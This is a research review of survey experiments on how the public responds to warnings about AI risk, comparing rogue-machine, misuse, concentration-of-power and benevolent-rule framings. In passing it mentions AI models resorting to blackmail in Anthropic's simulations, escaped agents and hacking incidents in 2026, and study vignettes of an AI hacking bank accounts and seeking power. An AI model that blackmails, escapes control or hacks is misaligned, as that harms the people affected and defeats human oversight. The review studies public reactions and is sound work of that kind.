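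Everyone in the study received a warning, so there was no comparable group that read about something else. People who have just watched a video about AI and extinction have AI in mind when they list causes of extinction. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi make it likely that the direction of the change is right, but it is unclear how much of the 6.8 points the warning itself produced.

The scoring of the lists is also a problem. Georgiadis counted participants as more aware if they moved AI up the list, and counted everyone else, including those who moved it down, as showing no effect. Suppose answers vary at random, and that without any message 15 percent of participants would move AI up on a second try and 15 percent would move it down. The method would then report greater awareness in 15 percent of participants. It also hides those who took AI less seriously after the warning, who matter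 most for the question of dismissal.

The change in the average probability avoids this scoring problem because decreases offset increases. Comparisons between the items are harder to trust. For instance, videos raised the estimate by 4.8 points more than articles did, but the two also differed in speaker, outlet and argument.

In the survey at Soares's Harvard talk, which also had no control group, 29 of the 89 people raised their estimate of existential risk and 6 lowered it. Kestin and Soares also grouped people by how much they had already heard about the subject. Of the 15 who had heard only a little, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it, and their average estimate rose by 12 points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the average estimate rose by 3 points.

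None of the 15 newcomers moved down, although they are the people one would expect to find the argument outlandish. This is evidence that warnings about rogue machines don't commonly backfire on newcomers, but it is weak. With so small a sample, the true share who would move down could still be as high as 18 percent. These newcomers had also chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and people inclined to dismiss the subject had probably stayed at home. They also heard more than a one-sided warning, since Kestin put counterarguments to Soares for about 35 minutes after Soares had spoken for 13.

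### A better comparison in the danger packet

The danger packet that Hou and colleagues gave to one group of readers contained some of the strongest warnings used in any of these studies. Its three texts were an overview of catastrophic risks, including AI systems whose goals drift or that seek power, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of the danger, and a report by the AI company Anthropic on simulations in which models resorted to blackmail. Yet the evidence from readers' answers before and after the packet was inconclusive on fear of losing control of AI. Agreement with statements about losing control fell slightly, by 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

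This may be because the statements about control, like those about safety testing, changed between the two surveys, and the later ones were more drastic. The published averages show that agreement fell by between 0.29 and 0.75 points in the four groups that read neutral explainers. The later statements were evidently harder to agree with, but agreement held up best among readers of the danger packet. They ended up about 0.2 points more worried about control than the two groups that read about language models, which was the closest topic. Hoes and Gilardi found a similar effect on a scale of the same length.

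The same comparison strengthens the result for safety testing. Confidence that testing can make AI safe rose by 0.13 to 0.27 points in the neutral groups but fell by 0.32 points among readers of the danger packet, so the change of questions cannot explain the fall. Hou and colleagues did not design the danger packet for this comparison, and the reading test removed 3 percent of the packet's readers but 10 percent of the other groups. But people were randomly assigned to the groups, so this is better evidence than the before-and-after change alone.

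### The Terminator problem

Many people who work on AI risk worry that a warning about machines escaping control will remind readers of *The Terminator* and lead them to dismiss it. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, came close to testing this. In March 2020 they showed a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults a definition of AI. Some participants also read that AI "could spell the end of humanity", some read that it could solve many of the world's problems, some read both sentences and some read neither. The researchers separately randomized which pictures participants saw: none, virtual assistants such as Siri, friendly personal robots, or killer machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. Everyone then answered three questions about developing, funding and banning AI, which the researchers combined into a 0-to-4 score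 of support for AI.

The sentence about the end of humanity had little effect by itself. Support averaged 2.41 among readers who saw it and 2.50 among those who read neither sentence, a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations that was not significant. The film pictures had no clear overall effect either. The combination of text and pictures did matter, and support was lowest of all sixteen groups, at 2.22, among people who saw the warning with pictures of killer machines. If the pictures had made readers dismiss the warning, support in that group should have been higher than among other readers of the same sentence.

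The score measures support for AI, not whether people found the message silly. On average, only about 120 people were assigned to each combination of text and picture, too few to estimate the result for any one combination precisely. The control group was not quite neutral, since the definition that everyone read mentioned computers "being able to think for themselves". Even so, the experiment gives no sign that science-fiction imagery weakens a warning.

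Newer focus groups suggest that films play a more complicated role. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek* after hearing about a real AI incident. The session's script included an acknowledgment that the risk sounds like Hollywood. Participants needed the real example before they found catastrophe plausible. Mentioning a film therefore doesn't necessarily mean rejecting the argument, since a participant may mention *The Terminator* because it is the only picture of the danger they have.

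### Why some people reject the warning

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In a Rethink Priorities poll, 59 percent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed.

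For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked a new online sample of 1,101 Americans for their view of the statement and their reasons, then sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed into themes. One comment could contain several themes, so the shares below overlap. The four broad reasons in the left column are a rough grouping that the original analysis did not use.

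| Broad reason | Theme in the comments | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Implausibility | AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| | AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| | AI is not capable enough, for example because it has no feelings | 5.0% |
| | The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| | AI has no physical body | 0.6% |
| Other priorities | Other problems matter more | 36% |
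| Trust that people stay in control | People control AI and will go on doing so | 8.8% |
| Distrust of the speakers | No such theme | none |

A further 8.8 percent mentioned AI's benefits, which fits none of the four reasons. Some of these people thought AI would improve humanity's chances of survival, while others accepted it was dangerous but disliked the gloomy tone.

The most common objection was that other problems matter more, but people who gave this reason were often not dismissing AI risk. A person can think AI is dangerous and still put climate change first, as Rethink Priorities recognizes when it points out that such people might still support action on AI. Climate change came up often in the comments. Younger people gave this reason more than older people, by 43 to 28 percent. The statement's wording makes this objection likely because it ranks AI beside nuclear war and pandemics,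 and many comments disputed that comparison. To measure how many of the objections the comparison caused, researchers could show a random half of a sample the same sentence without its last clause.

The comments about implausibility come closer to dismissal, but many stop short of it, and some people who doubted extinction worried about other harms from AI. Those who answered "not yet" often treated AI's present limits as reason enough to ignore the risk, without explaining why the limits would last or why there would be time to react later. Some comments about control contained factual mistakes, such as the belief that AI can do only what it is programmed to do. All these answers predate the escapes and hacking incidents of 2026, which may have made "not yet" and "people are in control" harder to believe.

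Only about ten of the 342 people who disagreed mentioned science fiction, surprisingly few given how much campaigners worry about that objection. Films may still have influenced others, because people may not know why they reject a claim. Rethink Priorities warns that the stated reasons may be rationalizations of a gut reaction. Someone with several reasons may also keep disagreeing after the one they wrote down is answered. To find out which reasons affect agreement, a researcher would have to answer one of them, for example by explaining how software without a body can cause harm, and see whether agreement rises compared with a control group.

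### Distrust of the people who warn

It is striking that these comments express no distrust, since distrust is common in published criticism of existential warnings. A 2023 editorial in the science journal *Nature* called the warnings fearmongering and likened them to a magician's sleight of hand. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) objects that the editorial dismissed leading scientists such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and argues that the case for ignoring a possible extinction should have to meet an extremely high standard. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers thought a survey of AI experts might have used slanted questions about extinction, because the group behind it had received money from backers of campaigns on the subject.

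*Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyzes public speakers' arguments about AI risk, includes some that dismiss the concern outright. One speaker attributed talk of existential risk to men's anxiety about losing status to smarter machines. Two others attributed the fear to fiction and culture. None of these arguments depends on whether AI could escape control. But very few people made them, and six speakers complained instead that complacency and denial were holding safety back.

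Ordinary respondents may not have mentioned distrust because Rethink Priorities asked them about a one-sentence statement rather than the people who signed it. When Politico's pollsters raised the subject in September 2026, 26 percent said that AI leaders' warnings were marketing. Together, these results suggest that many people have this suspicion, even if it isn't their first objection.

Warnings may also raise concern more when people trust the outlet. Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* reports a follow-up in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven media items. Concern on a scale from 0 to 10 rose by 0.7 and 0.9 points after two items from Fox News, an outlet that just under 60 percent of the items' readers and viewers trusted to some degree. It rose by 1.3 to 1.5 points after items from *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and *Time*, each of which more than 80 percent trusted.

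Estimates of the chance of extinction did not follow this pattern. They rose by about 8 points after the Fox News video, as much as after the *Economist* article. They rose by 11 points after a *Time* article by the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky but by about 4 after another *Time* article, so the outlet cannot be the whole explanation. With 50 people per item and again no control group, these gaps are only suggestive. Still, average concern rose after every item, even those from the least trusted source.

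### The missing measurement

None of these studies compares how often people dismiss warnings about rogue machines with how often they dismiss warnings framed another way. The closest is probably *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, an Oxford master's dissertation with 1,200 American participants, which found that fear and the credibility of the message were key to raising perceived risk. Finding a message less credible is similar to dismissing it, but not the same.

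Average effects cannot show whether a warning invites dismissal, because shifts in opposite directions partly cancel out. An average rise in concern of 0.25 points could mean that 40 percent of readers moved up one point while 15 percent, irritated by the message, moved down one. A direct test would ask readers of each framing whether the warning was exaggerated and whether the speaker had something to gain, and then have them restate the argument in their own words. This would distinguish readers who dismissed the warning as hype without being able to say what it was from those who could explain it and name the step they rejected.

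Survey experiments can miss people who would never start reading a warning. Survey companies pay participants to look at the whole text, and Hou and colleagues even quizzed theirs on it. On a news site, a person who finds the headline absurd can scroll past. That may help explain why existential warnings can raise concern in an experiment yet come last when people choose the most compelling of several messages, as they did in a MaxDiff test reported in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025).

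## Does it matter whether AI is described as a misused tool or as an agent?

In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, more Americans worried about people who use AI than about autonomous AI agents, so a campaigner might describe AI as a tool that people misuse. The campaigner could change the story about who causes the harm, change only the verbs, or tell readers what an AI system can and cannot do or feel. In experiments, the story strongly affects whom people blame, while the verbs hardly matter. It is still unclear whether a warning about misuse raises more concern than a warning about an agent.

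### Ten arguments and one about music

The closest thing to a direct comparison is an informal survey that Katja Grace reported in September 2024, in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Grace and Nathan Young polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main round. Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity "go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read either one of ten arguments for the danger or a control argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the likelihood again. The control was also introduced as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute substantially to making music.

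In the main round, 20 percent of people raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent did not change it. Estimates averaged 24 percent, with a median of 11 percent, and the ten real arguments raised the average by "about 1.3%". AI Impacts does not say whether this means percentage points, which would bring the average to about 25.3 percent, or a relative increase, which would bring it to about 24.3 percent. Either change is much smaller than the 6.8-point rise in Georgiadis's study of news articles and videos, although her participants saw a whole article or video, while participants here read a short summary.

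Grace noticed that arguments about "normal human processes getting out of hand" raised estimates most, followed by those about "bad new agents". The table summarizes the arguments from AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. The matches to the five framings are approximate and were not part of the survey.

| Place | Argument | Gist | Nearest framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top three | Human non-alignment | AI gives some people the power to bring about a future that most others would find catastrophic | Concentration of power |
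| | Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up the development of other dangerous technologies and gives more people access to them | Misused tool |
| | Loss of control via speed | Events move too fast for people to make real choices | None |
| Next three | Second species | AI surpasses humans and dominates them, as humans dominate other animals | Rogue machine |
| | Competent non-aligned agents | AI systems with goals that conflict with human welfare gain the power to pursue them | Rogue machine |
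| | Loss of control via inferiority | AI makes better decisions, so people hand most decisions over to it | Benevolent overreach |
| Lower | Powerful black boxes | Nobody understands how the systems work, so they are more likely to do unwanted things | Rogue machine |
| | Large impacts | AI will change a great deal, and large changes bring large risks | None |
| | Multi-agent dynamics | AI intensifies competition that can leave everyone worse off | None |
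| Last | Expert opinion | Well-placed experts see a substantial chance of catastrophe | None |

The results only partly fit the idea that arguments about AI as a tool do better than arguments about AI as an agent. Only one of the top three arguments is clearly about misuse. Grace counted the argument from inferiority among those about bad new agents, but it doesn't require a hostile AI, because people choose to give up control. The argument about competition getting out of hand also describes a human process, yet it did badly.

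### How much the ranking can bear

About 45 people read each of the eleven texts. One way to score a text is to subtract the share of its readers who lowered their estimate from the share who raised it. Over the whole main round, this balance was 20 − 15 = 5 points. For a group of 45 people with the same mix of answers, its standard error is

√((0.20 + 0.15 − 0.05²) ÷ 45) ≈ 0.088,

or about 9 points. If all eleven texts had exactly the same effect, luck alone would typically put the best one about 28 points above the worst.

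Even the overall rise is uncertain. Roughly 100 people moved up and 75 moved down, and if the two directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6 percent of the time. The gap between human processes and new agents is no more certain. If the six arguments in those two groups were equally effective, there would still be a one in ten chance that all three from one group finished above all three from the other. AI Impacts also does not report that anyone predicted this pattern in advance. A study comparing only two arguments would need about 550 readers per argument to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference in their balances.

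The control argument is another reason for caution about the ratings of how compelling people found each text. It ranked third from the top on that question but third from last in raising estimates, roughly where a control should be. All eleven texts scored between 2 and 3 for how compelling they were. Some participants may have rated whether the statements were believable, and the control's claim that AI will make a lot of music is quite believable. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of which argument supports its conclusion.

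The answer format also affected the results. Participants either typed a number, moved a slider or chose among buttons with ranges such as 5 to 25 percent. People with a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. Some of the changes in the survey are therefore due to imprecision. People with buttons gave substantially lower estimates before they read anything. Young attributes this to the buttons for "less than 1 percent" and "1 to 5 percent" making low answers seem more acceptable.

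Counterarguments had a larger effect. In the early version of the survey, each argument came with a few objections. For example, one objection to the second-species argument was that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them. Of the 40 people whose answers AI Impacts reports for this version, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. A split of 21 to 7 would happen by chance only about 1 percent of the time, so this is stronger evidence than the rise in the main round. But Grace and Young compared separate rounds rather than randomly assigning who saw objections. One reader of the report suggested adding a response to each objection, to test whether people react to an objection's substance or only to its presence.

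If the reversal is real, it matters more than the order of the arguments, because people who hear a warning about AI outside a survey will often also hear someone dispute it. The argument that works best on its own may not be the one that works best after people hear an objection.

The argument from expert opinion may have done poorly because it persuaded some participants to lower their estimates of the risk. The text gave figures for the experts' estimates, and one reader recalled 5 percent as the example. Half the participants gave estimates of about 11 percent or more, so many of those who trusted the experts had reason to lower theirs. Showing some readers the same text without the figures would test this explanation.

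### Human-like verbs

Critics of AI coverage often object to saying that a machine "thinks" or "decides", because they expect such words to make AI seem more powerful and its makers less responsible. The most direct test of this, an experiment by Hou and colleagues, found little effect of human-like wording overall. The researchers replaced verbs associated with people with more mechanical ones and changed who performed the action. For example, "AI is crafting content" uses a human-like verb and presents AI as acting on its own, while "AI is being used to produce content" does neither. The packet on recommendation systems described them as "smart engines" that make predictions in the human-like version, and as "complex sets of algorithms" that companies use to make predictions in the plain version.

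To measure how participants assigned responsibility, the researchers described harms such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer wrong information about allergies. Participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most responsible (1) to least (3). Before reading anything, they ranked users as most responsible on average (about 1.8), followed by developers or deployers (about 2.0) and the AI system (about 2.2).

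Hou and colleagues reported their results as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 6 in favor of no effect means the data are six times as likely if the wording makes no difference as if it does. The researchers treated factors above 3 as moderate evidence and factors between one third and 3 as inconclusive.

| Outcome | Factor favoring no effect, both technologies | Factor favoring no effect, language models only |
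|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of the user | 6.7 | 2.6 |
| Responsibility of the developer or deployer | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Responsibility of the AI system | 7.3 | 2.8 |
| Loss of human control | 7.1 | 1.9 |
| Confidence in safety testing | 8.0 | 3.1 |

The pooled results are fairly clear, but the results for language models, the focus of most warnings, are weaker. A Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the researchers expect if there is one. They allowed for effects of around half a point on the five-point scales, about twice what Hoes and Gilardi found for a set of headlines about human extinction. When the researchers halved the expected size, the evidence for language models became inconclusive on all five outcomes.

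The results on loss of control are inconclusive. Agreement with the statements on control, which were more drastic the second time, fell by 0.29 points among people who read human-like wording about language models and by 0.41 among those who read plain wording. This 0.12-point difference is in the direction the critics would expect, and its p-value of 0.12 implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.27 points. At the top of that range, changing a few verbs would have as large an effect as the extinction headlines did. But for recommendation systems the difference was in the other direction, which suggests that chance produced at least part of the difference for language models.

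An earlier experiment, reported in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024), also found no general effect of wording. Its 954 participants chose between pairs of fictional products, such as two AI tutors, one described in human-like terms and the other in plain terms. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the product with the human-like description, though there were exceptions for particular products. Of the people in the first study who chose the recommendation system IntelliTrade for their own use, 64 percent had seen the version that credited it with thinking. Like the neutral packets in the newer study, these descriptions contained no warnings. In a warning, changing who acts usually changes the danger as well. "AI could seize power" and "people could use AI to seize power" describe different threats, and evidence about product descriptions cannot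 show which one is more alarming.

In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, the danger packet described many systems that act on their own, but the study found no clear shift of responsibility toward the AI. The evidence favored no change in how readers ranked users and developers, and was inconclusive for the AI system. The packet may have changed how readers wrote, since they used more human-like language in short descriptions of a chatbot conversation after reading it than before. The researchers call this strong evidence, but their Bayes factor of 2.67 falls below their own threshold of 3.

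### Autonomy and awareness

A text can also state outright that an AI system acts independently or has feelings. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 2,702 people, in which an AI was described as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to sense and feel), both, or neither.

Describing a single AI as autonomous made people see AI in general as more threatening, but it did not increase their support for policies to regulate AI. Describing an AI as sentient had an inconsistent effect on perceived threat.

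This is compatible with the AI Impacts ranking, in which arguments about new agents did worse than arguments about human processes. Pauketat and colleagues compared an autonomous AI with one that was not autonomous, and did not test a story about criminals or dictators who use AI. Describing AI as an agent may well raise fear more than describing it as a harmless machine, but less than a good story about misuse would.

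In *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, advises advocates to define AI as a computer program that finds patterns in large amounts of data but "isn't aware or conscious like humans are". Its researchers recommend this definition partly because it seemed to calm people's fears that AI would take over. They regarded those fears as a distraction from biased data and discrimination, which they wanted people to think about instead.

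The project used several methods, some of which provide better evidence for this advice than others. The table draws on the project's methods supplement, where the FrameWorks Institute reports the samples, messages and questions.

| Method | People | Comparison | Relevant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot survey | 250 | The same people before and after they read one of five definitions | 21% said that their understanding of AI had changed |
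| Three survey experiments | 7,867 | Random groups that read a message or nothing | Two messages about human involvement lowered agreement that AI doesn't need humans by 4.4% and 6.2% |
| Focus groups | 36, in six groups | None | Talk moved from AI as an outside force to AI as something people control |
| Interviews | 100, in two rounds | The same people before and after they read a message | People who had feared a takeover seemed reassured |

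The pilot survey had no control group. All five definitions described AI as a way to process data, and only one mentioned awareness.

The large experiments had control groups, but they provide little evidence about the phrase "isn't aware or conscious". Both messages about human involvement contained it, along with a long account of the people who choose the data, design the system, monitor it and interpret its results. Any part of these messages could have caused the two drops in agreement, one of which was only marginally significant. The first experiment tested the definition by itself against a control group, but the published charts leave out that result. The questions covered whether AI can develop consciousness and whether it needs human input, but not whether AI might take over or cause human extinction.

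The claim about fear of takeover therefore rests on the conversations. According to FrameWorks Institute, participants who had argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over were "seemingly reassured" by the statement that it has no consciousness. This is a useful clue, but people in a focus group influence one another, and someone who has just been given an official-sounding definition may hesitate to contradict it. In the second round of interviews, the same texts also discussed corporate power, bias or human rights, so participants who seemed reassured may only have moved on to another subject.

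Many people associate consciousness with danger. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey in which 59 percent of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, and 14 percent disagreed. Among AI researchers, 46 percent agreed and 25 percent disagreed. Pauketat and colleagues found a possible reason. Describing an AI as sentient made people see it as more autonomous, while describing it as autonomous had a weaker effect on whether they saw it as sentient. People who learn that AI is not conscious may likewise conclude that it cannot act on its own.

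That conclusion could be wrong, since an AI system may not need awareness to be dangerous. The definition might also work less well now. The survey experiments ended in March 2023, more than three years before the news of OpenAI's escaped agents, and readers who remember that story may find "a program that finds patterns" less comforting. FrameWorks Institute acknowledges that the definition may also strengthen the belief that AI is objective and free of error because it lacks human failings.

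### Who gets the blame

A tool has no intentions, so people who think of AI as a tool look for a person to blame when something goes wrong. The FrameWorks Institute calls one version of this habit "bad actors, not rigged systems". People assume technology is neutral and meant to be helpful, treat harm as an exception, and blame whoever misused the technology. They then want to stop the wrongdoer and see less need to regulate the companies that built the system. The misused-tool framing might therefore raise concern about AI but direct it away from the industry, which could be a serious problem.

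The researchers identified this habit from how people talk about AI. They did not run an experiment comparing support for regulation between people warned about misuse and people warned about a rogue machine. People can also blame users and still want rules for companies, just as they can blame drunk drivers and want safer cars. The habit is a good reason to run that experiment, but it does not show what the result would be.

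There is much better evidence that the framing changes whom people blame. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) kept the harm constant and varied the AI's role. In every version, an AI system hacked into bank accounts and people lost money. In the misuse version, a user told the AI to make money by hacking. In another, the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack. In the third, the AI decided on its own to seek power and hacked the accounts to pay for it. Between 52 and 56 people from Britain and the United States read each version and rated the AI and the user separately, from 0 to 100.

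| Version | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user orders the hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 74 | 50 |
| The AI seeks power and chooses to hack | 73 | 49 |

When the AI chose the harmful method, people shifted most of the blame from the user to the AI. Giving the AI a desire for power did not shift more blame to it, although only that version resembles a typical warning about rogue machines. An AI that carries out an ordinary request in a terrible way seems to be enough of an agent for people to blame it. Carro and Lagnado measured blame, not fear, so the power-seeking version might still have been the most frightening.

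People still judged a human more harshly than an AI for the same act. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI ordered a person to hack the accounts, the AI's average blame was 57, compared with 87 for a human who gave that order to an AI.

Describing AI as a misused tool or as an agent leaves open what to think about the company behind it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of legal judgments, suggests that a story about a rogue machine doesn't automatically lead people to consider the company, even though someone built the machine. In the study, 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and an AI system that deleted a business's data. They divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. Among those who passed a check on the details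 of both their cases, 36 percent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. Those who saw the AI systems they used every day as having plans or feelings were only slightly more likely to do so, and that weak link could easily be due to chance.

The researchers then told all participants that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. One participant had first assigned 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. Moving the AI's share to the company would have raised the company's share to 55 percent. Instead, the participant lowered it to 30 percent and raised the victim's share to 25 and the user's to 45.

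Such an extreme shift was unusual, but partial ones were common. In 73 percent of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, some of the fault that would have gone to a fully responsible company went instead to the victim, the user or both. Much of this could be because people scaled up everyone's share in proportion. By a stricter measure that accounts for such scaling, the victim or user gained extra fault in 27 percent of cases. No group repeated the first task unchanged for comparison, so ordinary inconsistency may also explain some of the changes.

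Blaming the AI therefore does not reliably lead people to blame its developer. They seem more likely to do so when the story gives the developer a role. In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer to the bank-hacking case. In the misuse version, the developer's own tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, but the company released it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants rated the developer's blame at about 78 out of 100 on average, even though a malicious user had ordered the crime. They judged the developer about as harshly when the AI chose to hack and the developer had merely skipped the tests. In both versions, adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user and left those of the AI largely unchanged.

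This weakens the objection that warnings about misuse necessarily excuse the industry. A warning about a terrorist using a chatbot can also hold responsible the company that knew what the chatbot could do. But the developer in these stories had clearly behaved badly, and the ratings might be much lower for a company that had tested its system carefully and missed the problem.

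## How do people respond to warnings about concentrated power and well-meaning AI rule?

The concentration-of-power framing treats a company or government as the danger itself, whereas a warning about misuse may blame a company for helping a criminal. Researchers have tested the concentration-of-power and benevolent-overreach framings less than the others. The AI Impacts survey included an argument close to each, but too few people read those arguments to show how well either framing works.

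Larger studies address related questions. Those on concentrated power measure which messages British adults find persuasive and whether they want to rein in billionaires. They don't test whether a warning makes these adults expect a company or government to seize control. Studies related to well-meaning AI rule measure whether people accept AI making public decisions, but not whether they see danger in an AI that governs well.

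### Money, power and decisions

Surveys often do not distinguish between wealth inequality, in which the owners of AI get rich while others lose income; political domination, in which some people use AI to control the rest; and loss of human decision-making, in which AI makes choices people used to make, whoever owns it.

AI could concentrate wealth, strengthen authoritarian control, or take over decisions from people, and each can happen without the others. A company could use AI to enrich its shareholders without affecting elections. A government could use it to hunt down critics without making anyone richer. A hospital could let software decide which patients go first without anyone gaining money or power. Someone who tells a pollster that AI will benefit the rich may never have thought about a coup. People do seem able to distinguish these outcomes, since authoritarian control ranked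 well above inequality in the Clearer Thinking study.

### "Those people up there"

The largest study of messages about power is Diffusion's *UK Compass*. Diffusion, which advises campaigners on political messages, had YouGov survey 2,911 UK adults in November and December 2025. The analysis covers 2,774 of them after weighting. Diffusion also held five online focus groups with 48 people in April 2026.

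In the survey, 68 percent thought AI would mainly benefit "the wealthiest households and corporations", while 10 percent thought it would benefit the working or middle class. Diane, a former teacher in one of the focus groups, said, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." This may partly be an old belief about Britain applied to AI, since 62 percent chose being given opportunities as what determines success, while 27 percent chose hard work.

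Diffusion sorted respondents into six "mindsets" and found that those most anxious about AI were also the most eager to rein in billionaires. Part of that link comes from how Diffusion formed the mindsets, because it grouped people by their level of concern and their views on who gains from AI.

While 85 percent wanted stronger laws on AI, 80 percent also distrusted the government's ability to control it, and some focus-group participants thought the industry had written the government's policy. These people could accept a warning about powerful companies and still doubt that any law would help.

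### Five messages on a dial

Survey respondents listened to five recorded messages in random order. They moved a slider between 0 and 100 as they listened, starting from 50, and gave a considered rating of each message afterwards.

| Message | What it called for | Slider at 10 seconds | Rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Consent and payment before AI companies use people's work | 61.8 | 75.4 |
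| Independent regulator | Legal powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems | 61.4 | 72.7 |
| Workers | A seat at the table for workers and unions | 61.9 | 72.2 |
| Long-term | Human control of AI and safeguards against runaway risks | 53.9 | 70.4 |
| Innovation and growth | A flexible approach that favors innovation, with clear rules | 62.5 | 67.1 |

The copyright message accused tech firms led by American billionaires of robbery, and the workers message accused global corporations of planning to replace British workers and pocket the profits. Both are mainly about wealth, and none of these messages is strictly a warning about political domination, so the 5-point gap between the copyright and long-term messages can't show whether people fear domination more than rogue machines. Every respondent rated every message, so there was no control group to show whether any message changed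 opinions.

Diffusion concludes that the best predictor of a message's success is whether it names who is responsible, a concrete harm and a remedy. That is plausible, but five messages that also differ in topic and tone are too few to establish it. The steepest rise in the test, 11.6 points in eight seconds, came at the copyright message's line "that's not progress; it's robbery". Blunt moral language may have mattered as much as naming who is responsible.

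Slider ratings are ambiguous, as in any dial test. When the workers message accused corporations, ratings from two mindsets fell just below the neutral point of 50. Diffusion interprets this as opposition to the corporations' plans rather than to the message, but it interprets the long-term message's low ratings as a sign that listeners weren't engaged.

In the focus groups, one participant called the idea of losing control to AI "scaremongering" and compared it to the fears about computers in the year 2000, and another said you could just pull the plug. By contrast, people in all five groups complained without prompting that the rich would benefit. People may therefore be less likely to dismiss a message about who gains from AI, though they may also find little new in it.

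### Wealth or domination

One comparison in the survey comes close to separating people's responses to wealth from their responses to domination. People chose between reining in "billionaires and wealthy corporations" and supporting the businesses and scientists who develop technologies like AI. The wealth version described the billionaires as using AI to "expand their fortunes" at the expense of jobs and wages, while the takeover version described them as using it to "take over and control" too much of people's lives and the country. The table draws on the charts in Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, an edition of the same report.

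| Mindset | Share of adults | Rein in billionaires, wealth version | Rein in billionaires, takeover version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed Populists | 19.5% | 91% | 85% |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16.3% | 77% | 81% |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24.1% | 68% | 66% |
| Uncertain Middle | 11.1% | 55% | 55% |
| Hopeful Regulators | 12.8% | 44% | 41% |
| Market Optimists | 16.3% | 31% | 42% |

The averages, weighted by the size of each mindset, are about 63 percent for the wealth version and 64 percent for the takeover version. If a random half of the sample saw each version, the true difference is unlikely to be more than about 5 points. But Diffusion describes random assignment only for a different comparison. Both versions mention the "unchecked power" of billionaires, so even the wealth version is partly about power.

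According to the report, the takeover wording did slightly better among the most populist mindsets, but the chart shows the opposite for the Alarmed Populists, the most worried group. The takeover wording gained the most, 11 points, among the Market Optimists, the group most excited about AI. This may be because people who accept others getting rich can still object to being controlled. But with six mindsets to compare, a gap of this size could be due to chance.

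Support for reining in billionaires crosses party lines in Britain. Among people who intended to vote for the right-wing populist party Reform UK, 55 percent favored reining in billionaires and 34 percent favored supporting business. Conservatives split almost evenly, while 90 percent of Green voters favored reining in billionaires. These figures measure views people already held, not whether an argument changed their minds.

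Diffusion randomly assigned people to three versions of a question about how important it was for the government to create strong AI laws. Adding "rather than relying on technology from the United States" raised support by 10 percentage points compared with the neutral version. Adding "before China does" raised it by 2 points. With about 925 people per version, chance could easily explain the 2-point difference but not the 10-point one. However, people could also agree with the wording about the United States simply because they want more British technology. That wording also tests only concern about dependence on another country, which is one kind of concentrated power.

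### When AI makes public decisions

Britons with different mindsets disagree about billionaires, but support for human oversight is common to all the groups. Even among Market Optimists, those who thought it important for a person to oversee decisions that affect others outnumbered those who didn't by 68 percentage points. The oversight question is easier to say yes to than the one about billionaires because it doesn't make people choose between two desirable things.

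*Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) instead described a specific decision, the EU's annual budget. In April 2019, 572 members of a German online panel each read one of three short texts, assigned at random. In the texts, politicians would decide the budget, an AI system would decide it alone, or an AI system would suggest decisions for politicians to pass. Participants then rated the process and its result on five-point scales. The table shows how far ratings for the two AI versions differed from those for politicians deciding alone.

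| What people rated | AI suggests, politicians pass | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' influence on the decision | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| Fairness and appropriateness of the process | No significant difference | −0.35 |
| Chance of reaching the budget's goals | No significant difference | −0.22 |
| Acceptance of the decision | No significant difference | −0.35 |

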